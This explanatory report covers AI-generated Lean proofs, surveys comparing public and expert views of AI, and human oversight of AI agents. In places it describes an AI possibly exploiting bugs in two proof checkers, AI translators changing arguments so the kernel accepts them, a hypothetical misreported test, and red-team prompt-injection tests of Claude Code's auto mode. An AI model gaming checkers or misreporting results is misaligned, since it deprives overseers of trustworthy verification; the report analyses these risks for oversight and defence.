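The first line is the statement that if A and B are both true, then B and A are both true. The name *h* refers to the proof that A and B are true. The second line is the proof, which takes the right half of *h* (a proof of B) and then the left half (a proof of A). Lean would reject the proof if the halves were in the other order, because it needs the proof of B first.

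Longer proofs work the same way, with many more steps. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. Subramanian (2026) explains in *Lean*, the notes of an MIT lecture, that this suits AI because the check doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof. The kernel will reject an AI model's proof if any step is wrong, however convincing the proof looks.

Authors can also build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems that the kernel has already checked (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Hales explains that few mathematicians used to check their work this way because it took so much labor. Translating the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, into a formal language took about 20 years of human work. This year, an Anthropic model produced 13 million lines of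 Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

### Whether the statement is the right one

The kernel can't check whether a formal statement matches what a mathematician meant to prove. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example from Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. His Lean version looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

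Someone would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. Suppose someone tries to exclude zero from Buzzard's version but types "a < 0" instead of "a > 0". No natural number is below zero, so the theorem would apply to no numbers, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

An expert would spot a mistake like this at a glance in a short formal statement. One of OpenAI's October results concerns the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that the result's formal statement is only nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the function, which leaves little room for error. But a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions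 that Mathlib lacks.

The classification of finite simple groups has a similar problem. The theorem lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, including 26 exceptional groups that fit no general pattern. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, present a proof of 43.1 million lines, and they found an issue in a published human argument while working on it. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked the definitions of the exceptional groups carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that the AI managed to prove it.

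That is good evidence against some mistakes but not others. If the definition of one exceptional group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and have no proof. But if a definition were loose enough to let in groups that don't belong, the theorem would be easier to prove.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 open problems. About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. The next day, OpenAI announced that it was withdrawing three of them because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

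None of the three had Lean code, so no kernel had checked the argument, and finding the error meant rereading it. A reader can easily miss a wrong sign in a long calculation, but a formal version would have failed at that step. Leech and colleagues report that another 14 papers had needed repairs by 10 October, which they consider normal for new mathematics.

The withdrawals also show how an error can spread when an AI produces many connected papers at once. Another manuscript solves a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution. It relies on two new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. Someone could check every line of that paper and still accept a false result if either of those results was wrong.

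Lean code doesn't guarantee that a paper's main result is right either. Buzzard writes that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said otherwise, and Buzzard's impression is that it published before some of the formal proofs were finished.

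This could also explain why many papers have no Lean code, so its absence isn't evidence of a mistake. But a formal proof can also be unfinished because the argument doesn't work, and *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". This catalogue, on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, sorts 188 of the papers by subject so that specialists can find the ones in their field. It also marks which families of related papers have Lean code. That is a sensible way to decide what to read first, though some papers in a marked family may not have a formal proof.

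In mid-November, Buzzard wrote that nobody had systematically tested many of the formal proofs, though he had no reason to think they would fail. The tests are mostly easy for experts, but covering 722 papers would take many experts.

### Checking the Riemann proof in a day

Mathematicians can check a formal proof quickly when enough of them care about the result. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis, which is about where the zeta function equals zero, was one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in the proof. The communities had worked through the four questions that Buzzard recommends asking about any AI-written proof.

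| Question | What people did for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the theorem? | Used the statement already in Mathlib, which experts had vetted |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared its theorem with Mathlib's |
| Is the proof valid? | Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it |

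The first answer was unusually strong. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) explains that the statement was in Mathlib before the proof existed, so Alpöge couldn't have tailored it to the proof.

Compiling the code can take a very powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He told the company he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

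The third question matters because code can compile without proving anything. Lean lets an author mark a gap with the word "sorry" to fill in later, or assume the theorem as an extra axiom. Sutherland (2026) confirmed in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker checked the entire proof in under 28 minutes.

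Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, so one Claude product was checking the work of another. This would be a weakness if nobody else had run the checks, but other people reproduced the results on their own machines. If Claude Code had misreported a test to Sutherland, their results would not have been affected.

### When the checker is wrong

Proof checkers are software, so they can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof, produced with the help of AI, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the proof exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel. Three days later, another user reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug, and Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour.

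More worryingly, the proof had also passed nanoda, a checker that another programmer wrote independently. Nanoda had a different bug, and the proof's bad step was where neither program would detect it. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before Lean's was reported, but the proof had passed an older version of nanoda. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen the report about nanoda.

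A careless human author is very unlikely to hit two unrelated bugs at once, but an AI model trying to get a proof accepted might find them. De Moura argues that independent checkers still work as long as people keep them up to date. That seems right, because a model has to find another bug for each additional checker, and nanoda caught all the other kernel mistakes that an AI search later found. The communities also checked the Riemann proof with two checkers that have formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

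### Accepting a proof without understanding it

According to KIberblick, nobody understood the Riemann proof when the communities certified it. The communities wrote that they looked forward to work that would help explain its new ideas. Mathematicians therefore know that the hypothesis is true and can use it, but they don't yet know why it is true or whether the proof's methods would solve other problems.

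Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he believes results verified in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". He thinks he knows a result is true only after he has studied it and convinced himself. In his view, mathematicians develop intuition by questioning their own mental pictures, and a certificate of correctness can't do this for them.

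Friedman is right that a certificate doesn't provide understanding. The appeal to authority is less of a problem, because anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the checks, which isn't possible with a journal's peer review. Mathematicians have also always relied on results they haven't checked. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this reliance a "trust bottleneck" and describes Lean as a way to relieve it.

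Reading the paper that comes with a formal proof may help less than one would expect. In September, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can blow up under certain conditions. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. An AI that translates a proof into Lean succeeds when the kernel accepts the result, and it may change the argument to achieve this. The formal theorem can be true while the written argument contains an error, which matters to anyone who borrows a step from the paper.

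They also prove that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, a task they describe as harder than any computational problem. This rules out a fully automatic translator that is always faithful, but an expert can still read one nine-line statement and see that it is right.

Mathematicians who check their own papers are in a better position, because they know what they meant to say. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes having an AI write the Lean code for research papers and then checking the formal statements. About ten hours of classes were enough to prepare even someone who was "likely the *worst* student in the class". Taylor uses fully automatic translation to check quickly that a theorem is correct, and personally guides the definitions and statements to explore the structure of a proof, but thinks that careful formalisation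 by hand gives the deepest understanding. In a long paper, which may have five or six main parts, verifying each part lets mathematicians take bigger risks with the next.

Some objections are unrelated to the proofs' correctness. In its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics complains that mathematicians never asked for the work, and that an advisory group had said AI companies shouldn't test advanced problems on internal models.

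### What carries over to software and science

Some software can have the same kind of guarantee. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used data compression program, into Lean, passed its tests and then proved the new version correct. The theorem, which appears in slides from Lean (2026), is that compressing and then decompressing any data within a set size limit gives back the original, whereas tests could only have checked this for some examples.

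But the theorem covers only part of what people want from a compression program. A compressor that left every file unchanged, paired with a decompressor that did nothing, would also satisfy it. Tests still matter, as does checking that the files get smaller. Lorica's *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (2026), an interview with de Moura, discusses the growing importance of specifications, the exact statements of what a program should do.

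Most software is harder to specify than zlib. The engineer fixing the online shop might want to prove that each order produces exactly one payment. She would first have to decide whether two presses of the button a minute apart are one order or two, which depends on what customers want. The payment company's systems are outside her code, so she would also have to assume that they work as documented. And unlike the statement of the Riemann hypothesis, a shop's requirements may change every month.

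Where a specification is possible, people have much less to read. Reviewers who can't keep up with thousands of lines of AI-written code might manage a page of requirements, if a kernel checked the proof that the code met them. They would need to read that page very carefully, because the kernel would also certify code that met a mistaken requirement.

Science benefits less from formal proof. The ecologist whose code dropped some of the recent bird counts could specify that the calculation must use every count, and a formal proof would then catch the mistake. But the proof couldn't show that the volunteers had counted the birds properly, or that her formula was a good way to measure the decline.

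## The general public compared with practitioners

In surveys, the public expects much less good to come from AI than experts do. But both groups worry about wrong answers to about the same extent, and it isn't clear that the public trusts AI's answers any less. One might expect it to, because a mathematician with a Lean proof doesn't have to trust the AI that wrote it, while someone who asks a chatbot about a dispute with their landlord rarely has a check like that.

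### AI experts and the public on the same questions

The best comparison comes from two surveys that Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, ran in the second half of 2024. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 5,410 US adults with those of 1,013 AI experts. The US adults came from a panel that Pew recruits by randomly selecting home addresses.

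Pew counted people as experts if they lived in the United States, worked on something related to AI and had written for or presented at one of 21 AI conferences. The conferences ranged from NeurIPS, a leading venue for machine-learning research, to the AI in Finance Summit New York. The experts therefore included people who study AI's business uses or ethics, some of whom may never write code. A developer who uses a coding agent all day but doesn't publish or speak at conferences wouldn't have qualified. No one seems to have surveyed the public and working developers using the same questions.

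The table also draws on two companion chapters, *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (2025) and *Artificial intelligence in daily life* (2025).

| Answer | Experts | Public | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm me | 76% | 24% | +52 |
| AI will have a positive impact on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% | +50 |
| AI will have a positive impact on the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% | +39 |
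| Chatbots have been extremely or very helpful to me (users only) | 61% | 33% | +28 |
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% | +4 |
| Highly concerned about AI eliminating jobs | 25% | 56% | −31 |

Experts and the public differ most on whether they expect AI to benefit them personally, and hardly differ on accuracy. The public's greater uncertainty explains little of the gap in expected benefit. A third of the public was unsure whether AI would benefit or harm them, compared with 9% of experts, but among people who gave a definite answer, 84% of experts and 36% of the public expected to benefit.

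On some questions, the experts expected more disruption than the public did. 62% of experts thought AI would lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public, probably because more experts thought AI would drive people around better than human drivers do (51% versus 19%). Only about one in ten people in either group expected AI to have a positive impact on elections.

A newer but much smaller comparison found a similar gap. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) analysed answers collected in 2025 from 76 people who research or develop AI and 212 members of the public, most of them in Europe. Of the public, 83% thought AI's present impact on society was negative, compared with 46% of the specialists. When asked about its future impact, 77% of the public and 51% of the specialists thought it would be negative. The gap is smaller for the future partly because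 more specialists gave a negative answer, but the five-point difference represents only about four of the 76 specialists.

Loakman and Lin recruited through university mailing lists, social media, industry contacts, Reddit and a website for finding survey respondents. Their percentages may therefore be quite different from those for Europeans in general, and the similarity between the gaps in the two surveys, 37 and 39 points, is partly a coincidence. The direction of the gap is more convincing because it was the same in both surveys, which recruited people in very different ways.

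Pew surveyed the public again in February 2026, but not experts. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of 5,119 adults expected AI to have a negative impact on society over the next 20 years. Gizmodo's *Just 16% of Americans Believe AI Will Positively Impact Society* reports that 16% expected a positive impact. That is close to the 17% in 2024, although the earlier question asked about the impact on the United States. Experts' views may have changed since 2024, so the current gap between them and the public is unknown.

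The public is pessimistic about AI's effect on society, but many people find the tools useful. Three in ten adults told Pew that chatbots help their productivity, and only 5% said chatbots hurt it. These shares are of all adults, about half of whom don't use chatbots.

The public's apparent pessimism also depends on whether a survey makes people weigh AI's benefits against its harms. In the largest international study, 83% of people believed AI would bring a wide range of benefits. In a British survey, 77% felt enthusiastic about chatbots' possible benefits and 70% felt worried about their risks, which means many must have felt both.

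### Whether people trust the answers

The questions in that British survey, reported in *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026), are the closest match to those that researchers ask developers about trust. The 2,002 adults surveyed in December 2025 rated how far they trusted the accuracy of information from chatbots and other sources. Between 63% and 70% trusted chatbots at least somewhat on public services, elections, climate change, health and legal matters, but only 38% did on personal relationships.

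In DORA's 2025 survey, 70% of technology professionals trusted the quality of AI output at work at least somewhat. Together, this survey and Enock and Margetts's give no reason to think that developers trust AI more than the public does. But DORA offered five answer options while Enock and Margetts offered four, and people judge AI-written code by a different standard than an AI's answer about how to register to vote.

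Enock and Margetts's figures may also be too high for the British public as a whole. They matched their sample to the population by age, gender and region, but recruited it from an online panel. In their sample, 93% had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in an Ipsos survey for the BBC that they cite. People who use a source tend to trust it more, so a sample with more non-users would probably have reported less trust.

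A broader question gives a lower figure. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. The Rwandan newspaper The New Times reports that 46% were willing to trust AI systems. "AI systems" can include tools that screen job applicants or read medical scans, and people may object to those while trusting a chatbot to explain a tax form.

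Pew's question about inaccurate information is the only accuracy question in these surveys that was worded the same for both groups. But it was about people in general getting inaccurate information, so an expert could be confident of spotting errors herself and still worry about others. Similar levels of concern therefore don't show that the two groups trust the answers they get to a similar degree.

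### Whether people check the answers

In the Melbourne study, 66% of people said they relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% said they made mistakes in their work because of AI. These remain the main international figures on whether ordinary users check AI output. In a newer survey, Enock and Margetts asked about trust but not about checking.

The gap between the public's 66% and the figures for developers depends partly on how people who sometimes skip checks are counted. In Sonar's survey, for example, only 14% of developers disagreed that they always check AI-written code before committing it, 52 points below the public figure. But the 66% doesn't reflect how often people skip the check, so it may group someone who once sent an unread email with someone who never checks anything. Only 48% of Sonar's developers completely agreed that they always check, so up to 52%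 may sometimes skip it. Including all of them shrinks the gap to 14 points. The true difference could be anywhere between 14 and 52 points, or outside that range, because the two surveys asked different things.

The answers about mistakes are even harder to compare, because some mistakes are easier to discover than others. Nearly all the developers in Latif and colleagues' survey had accepted AI-written code with a subtle bug, compared with the 56% who reported mistakes in the Melbourne study. Buggy code often fails visibly later, but a person who never checks a chatbot's summary of a report may never learn that it was wrong.

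Office workers fall somewhere between the general public and developers. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers (people whose jobs mostly involve handling information) about 936 occasions when they had used AI at work. All of them used tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot at least once a week (Campus Technology, *Study*, 2025). Workers with more confidence in AI reported thinking less critically about its output, while those with more confidence in their own skills reported thinking more critically as they verified and refined the AI's answers and combined them with their own work.

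Suppose a lawyer and an office manager each ask a chatbot to summarise a lease. The lawyer knows what a break clause should look like, so she checks the summary against the original. The manager doesn't understand leases, assumes the chatbot understands them better, and forwards the summary. He is less likely than the lawyer to check it, and less likely to notice a mistake if he does. O'Brien and colleagues found a similar pattern among scientists, with newer programmers tending to trust the tool's ability more than their own.

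Lee and colleagues' result doesn't show that confidence in AI causes carelessness. Workers may be confident because the tool has proved reliable on that task, in which case checking less is sensible, or because they rarely check and so rarely find errors. The workers also judged their own thinking, and someone who checks habitually may not remember it as effort.

If this pattern holds, whether someone checks an AI tool's output depends as much on the task as on whether they are a practitioner. A developer asking about a rash is in the same position as the office manager, and so are developers working in unfamiliar areas, as some did in Huang and colleagues' study.

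### Why experts expect more from AI

Using AI more doesn't seem to make people more hopeful about it, though knowing more about it might. The share of American adults who use chatbots rose from a third in 2024 to about half in 2026 (the question also changed), while the share who expected a positive impact stayed about the same. Adults under 30 use AI more than older adults do, but are also more likely to expect it to harm society and themselves.

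Understanding AI may matter more for trust than using it does. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half of people in the Melbourne study didn't feel they understood AI. Jersey Finance's *Global Study* reports that low trust was associated with low AI literacy, and that only 39% of people had had any AI training. Training, literacy and trust were all higher in emerging economies than in advanced ones. But people in fast-growing economies may welcome new technology for other reasons, so the comparison between countries is weak evidence that teaching people about AI would make them trust it.

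Loakman and Lin provide the only evidence here on people with general technical knowledge. About 30% of their public sample, around 64 people, worked in technology outside AI, and their views didn't differ significantly from those of the other participants. The group is too small to rule out a moderate difference. Still, if technical knowledge were the main reason for experts' optimism, the technology workers' views should have been noticeably closer to the specialists'. This also suggests that AI experts' views on questions about society are a poor guide to those of ordinary developers.

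Among people who had used a chatbot, experts were almost twice as likely as the general public to find it very helpful. The ability to verify answers could explain the difference, because people who can spot bad answers can discard them and keep the good ones, while others have to accept every answer or do without. In a survey by AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre, 37% of Americans said it is easy to know whether information is true, while 62% said it is easy to tell fact from opinion.

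But the public's trust doesn't closely follow how easy an answer is to check. Enock and Margetts's respondents trusted chatbots about as much on legal matters as on public services, even though most people would find it easier to check a library's opening hours than whether a contract is enforceable. Experts could also find chatbots more helpful because they write better prompts or have more suitable work for them. A survey could test this explanation by showing both groups the same AI answers and asking whether they believed each one and how they would check it.

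Financial interest has clearer support as an explanation, at least on some questions. Pew found that 39% of experts at private companies had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 60% of experts at universities and 59% of the public. People who trust companies may also be more willing to work for them. In Loakman and Lin's survey, 31% of specialists thought companies should be able to train AI on public data without explicit consent, compared with 4% of the public. Loakman and Lin suggest a conflict of interest, since such data can help specialists' careers. Yet 64% of the specialists were against it, so self-interest evidently doesn't decide most of their answers.

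Some of the gap may reflect different circumstances rather than disagreement. An AI researcher whose skills are in demand could be right to expect personal benefits from AI, and a cashier whose shop is installing automatic tills could be right not to. About three quarters of both experts and the public expected fewer jobs for cashiers. About half or more of each group also expected fewer jobs for software engineers, so developers' interests are more mixed than AI researchers'.

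Self-selection almost certainly contributes too, because people who think AI will do harm are less likely to make a career of it. Enthusiasts may also have been more likely to answer the survey. Pew Research Center emailed 7,933 potential experts, and about 13% completed the questionnaire. The first invitations drew so few answers that Pew rewrote them to emphasise the topic and later added a $25 gift card. But differences in who replied can't plausibly explain the whole gap. If the people who didn't reply were only half as likely as those who did to expect a positive impact, the overall share would be about 32%, still nearly twice the public's.

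The experts were also mostly men, and in both groups men are more optimistic about AI than women. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive impact on the country, which implies that roughly three quarters of the experts were men. With equal numbers of men and women, about 50% of the experts would have expected a positive impact, and the gap with the public would have fallen from 39 points to about 33.

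People also trust the sources they choose to use. The American Press Institute found that Americans aged 13 and over trust chatbots less than local news, national news or influencers as a source of news. Among each source's own users, levels of confidence in the four were much closer. This supports comparing experts who use chatbots with members of the public who use them, but even in that comparison, Pew's experts were much more positive about chatbots.

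Finally, the two groups may be thinking of different things when they hear "AI". When Pew asked Americans in 2026 what technology came to mind first, about three in ten named chatbots and about one in ten mentioned robots or science fiction, whereas an engineer may think of a tool that fixes bugs. The public's opinion also varies by task. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in June, found that they were most open to AI translating for patients and least open to it deciding insurance claims. 60% were uncomfortable with AI being part of tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, while 30% were comfortable. They were generally open to AI in healthcare but wanted a person to review what it did.

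Different tasks can't fully explain the gap, because it remains on some questions that name the task, such as driving. Selection and differing stakes seem to explain more of the gap on questions about society than knowledge does, though none of these surveys can measure how much each contributes. The ability to verify matters more for whether people check, but it has had the least direct testing so far.

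### Where the two groups agree

Experts and the public largely agree about regulation. In 2024, 56% of Pew's experts and about six in ten members of the public worried more that the US government would regulate AI too little than too much. Most experts (57%) and most of the public (55%) also wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. In the Melbourne study of 47 countries, 70% of people thought regulation was necessary, and 43% thought the current rules were adequate.

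Among experts, 53% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, compared with 62% of the public. Similarly, 55% of experts and 59% of the public had little or no confidence in companies' willingness to develop and use AI responsibly. Experts at universities and companies answered differently, so the expert average depends on how many of each responded.

By February 2026, the share of the public without confidence in the government had risen to 67%. Party loyalty seems to affect these answers strongly. Since the change of president, the share of Republicans lacking confidence has fallen from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats has risen from 54% to 74%. Experts may have changed their minds as well, so their 53% may reflect views of the government in 2024 more than views of regulation in general.

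## What the difference implies for human oversight

Many rules and products depend on a person to catch an AI system's mistakes. Software developers are about as well equipped for this as anyone, because they can read the code, run tests and undo most changes. They still check selectively, and when Anthropic planted dangerous commands among paid testers' permission prompts, the testers approved about six in seven of them. People in other jobs often oversee AI without a developer's skills or tools, so it matters what they can realistically catch.

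### Overseers without a developer's tools

Suppose a town council uses an AI system to recommend which applications for housing support to refuse, and a caseworker has to confirm each refusal. She can't test the recommendations, because nobody has written down the right answer for each family. If she confirms a wrong refusal and the family doesn't appeal, she may never find out. A developer who approves a broken fix, by contrast, will often get a complaint or see an error message.

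The caseworker has some advantages too. She knows the rules on housing support, and in Anthropic's analysis of coding sessions, knowing the subject seemed to matter more than knowing how to program. She may also have 20 cases a day to review instead of hundreds of small actions. It is reasonable to expect her to notice a payslip that contradicts the system's summary, but not that the system slightly overestimates the income of everyone paid weekly, because no single case looks wrong. The supplier or an auditor would have to look for that error across hundreds of cases.

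People using a chatbot at home have even less information for checking an answer. They can open a source or ask a professional, but they may have asked the chatbot because they couldn't easily judge the answer themselves. Americans told Pew they wanted a person to review what AI does in healthcare, but that review protects patients only if the reviewer has the time and information to disagree with the AI.

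### What older research found about training and expertise

Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviews experiments on how people work with automated systems and decision aids. It finds that complacency, or poor monitoring of a machine, occurs when people are doing several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the machine for attention. Developers work in similar conditions when they write code in one window while an agent runs in another. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 58% found it very or extremely demanding to keep track of changes across files, sessions or agents. Half of all respondents said that agents had reduced their workload and also rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding.

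Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. For example, an engineer might not notice that customers are still charged twice because all the tests pass. In a commission error, the person follows the machine's bad advice, for example by accepting an agent's wrong explanation of the bug.

Experts showed complacency and automation bias, as beginners did. Simple practice didn't overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. Automation bias affected teams as well as individuals, so adding a second reviewer doesn't fully solve the problem.

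Expertise is still useful. An expert who looks at a line of code is more likely to see what is wrong with it, but expertise doesn't ensure that she looks. Training might also reduce errors without eliminating them. The review predates tools that explain their work in fluent prose, which could make people more complacent or give them more to check.

Recent evidence on AI tools is more limited but mostly consistent with earlier findings. Some analysts in Gu and colleagues' study missed mistakes despite a warning, and Wu and colleagues found no sign that knowing about security incidents made developers more careful.

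### More changes and less attention

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a team reviews 1,000 code changes a month and 2% of them are faulty. Reviewers catch 60% of the 20 faults, so eight get through. The team then adopts coding agents, which double the number of changes. Reviewers have half as long for each change and catch 40% of the faults.

| | Before agents | With agents | With more reliable agents |
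|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Fault rate | 2% | 2% | 0.67% |
| Faulty changes | 20 | 40 | 13.3 |
| Share of faults caught | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Faults that get through | 8 | 24 | 8 |

Doubling the number of changes would by itself raise the number of missed faults from eight to 16, and the weaker checking raises it to 24. To bring it back to eight, the fault rate *f* would have to fall to about 0.67%, a third of its earlier level (2,000 × *f* × 0.6 = 8).

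Agents could become reliable enough for the team to match its old record without reviewing anything. At a fault rate of 0.4%, only eight of the 2,000 changes would be faulty. But reviewers may become less alert as faults get rarer. At a fault rate of 0.67%, they would see one faulty change in 150 instead of one in 50. If they then caught only 20% of the faults, about 11 would get through.

The comparison makes the agents look a little worse than they are because the team also completes twice as many changes. The total number of missed faults triples, but the rate per change rises only by half, from 0.8% to 1.2%. The count also treats a crooked button and a double charge as equally bad.

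### Four responses

Companies could train people to review better and require them to review more. This makes most sense for rare changes that could do serious harm, because an expert has time to read them properly. Half of Wu and colleagues' respondents already require extra human review of high-risk changes. In the example, a second reviewer who independently caught 40% of the remaining faults would cut the number that get through from 24 to about 14. The real gain would probably be smaller, because she may review less carefully if she knows a colleague has already approved the change.

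The bigger problem is time. A rule that requires more review without providing the hours for it will mostly produce approvals from people who haven't read the change. It can also leave reviewers blamed for mistakes they had little chance of catching.

Automated checks don't run out of time, so companies could let them handle routine decisions. An improvement to a check also reaches every user at once. Anthropic had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, test the check in Claude Code's auto mode with simulated attacks. Anthropic then strengthened the check and had Apollo test it again with attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

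However, an automated check has the same weakness everywhere it runs. A tired engineer who approves a bad command endangers one project, but an attacker who finds a command the check always allows can try it on every customer. People who review only the rare cases that software refers to them may also get too little practice at judging them.

It can also be hard to tell how much a check contributes. Anthropic commissioned a test in which outsiders hid malicious instructions in content that its models would read. None of the attacks succeeded in auto mode, but fewer than one in 1,000 succeeded even with permissions bypassed, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop.

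Companies could also ask people to make fewer, larger decisions. An engineer with half an hour a day for supervision can spend 12 seconds on each of 150 permission prompts or five minutes on each of six plans. Plans also suit people who can't read code. The shop's owner could reject a plan to treat two orders placed a minute apart as one, because she knows customers sometimes want both. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers wanted agents to check in before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted them to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

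An agent can depart from a good plan or carry it out badly, and developers sometimes assume that it has done what they approved. A careless approval also does more harm when the decision is larger, because approving a bad plan lets through everything in it.

The remaining response is to limit what an agent can do and make its actions reversible. An engineer could give the agent a copy of the shop's database and no password for the real one. If the agent then deletes every order, she loses a few minutes, no matter who approved the command. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, in more than half of the answers the developers wanted agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. Reversibility also helps people without technical skills. The council could keep paying a family until the appeal deadline has passed, and the caseworker wouldn't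 need to understand the AI to reopen the case.

Someone has to notice an error before they can undo it, and nobody can take back a leaked password. Limits on agents make them less useful, since an agent with no access to a live system can't repair it overnight. Users who find the limits annoying may remove them, as many Claude Code users have done with permission prompts.

Most organisations will need some of each, but limits on access should probably come first, because they work even if no person or program notices the mistake. Automated checks can cover the routine actions that remain, leaving people more time to review plans and changes they can't undo. Requiring closer review of everything is the least promising option, because agents have made reviewers' attention scarce.

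### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for "high-risk" AI systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the current legal text, a high-risk system's design must let people oversee it effectively while it is in use. The system's provider, usually the company that develops it, either builds in the oversight measures or identifies measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Where appropriate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

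- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum work.

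The requirement on automation bias looks weak. Telling people that they may rely too much on a machine is a form of instruction, and Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions don't prevent the bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In the housing example, the supplier can put a warning on the caseworker's screen, but the council decides whether she gets 20 cases a day or 200. The power to override or stop a system is more useful, because she needs it as soon as she notices something wrong. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

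The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes two ways a system can be high-risk. The system may be a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment, or a safety component of one. The laws covering such products include those on toys and medical devices, according to *High-risk AI systems* by Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. A system can also be high-risk if it is meant for certain uses in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration or justice. The council's system would probably count as high-risk because housing support is an essential service.

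Article 14 doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment in force since July, postponed it from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the eight areas, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems already on the market by then generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly. Those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

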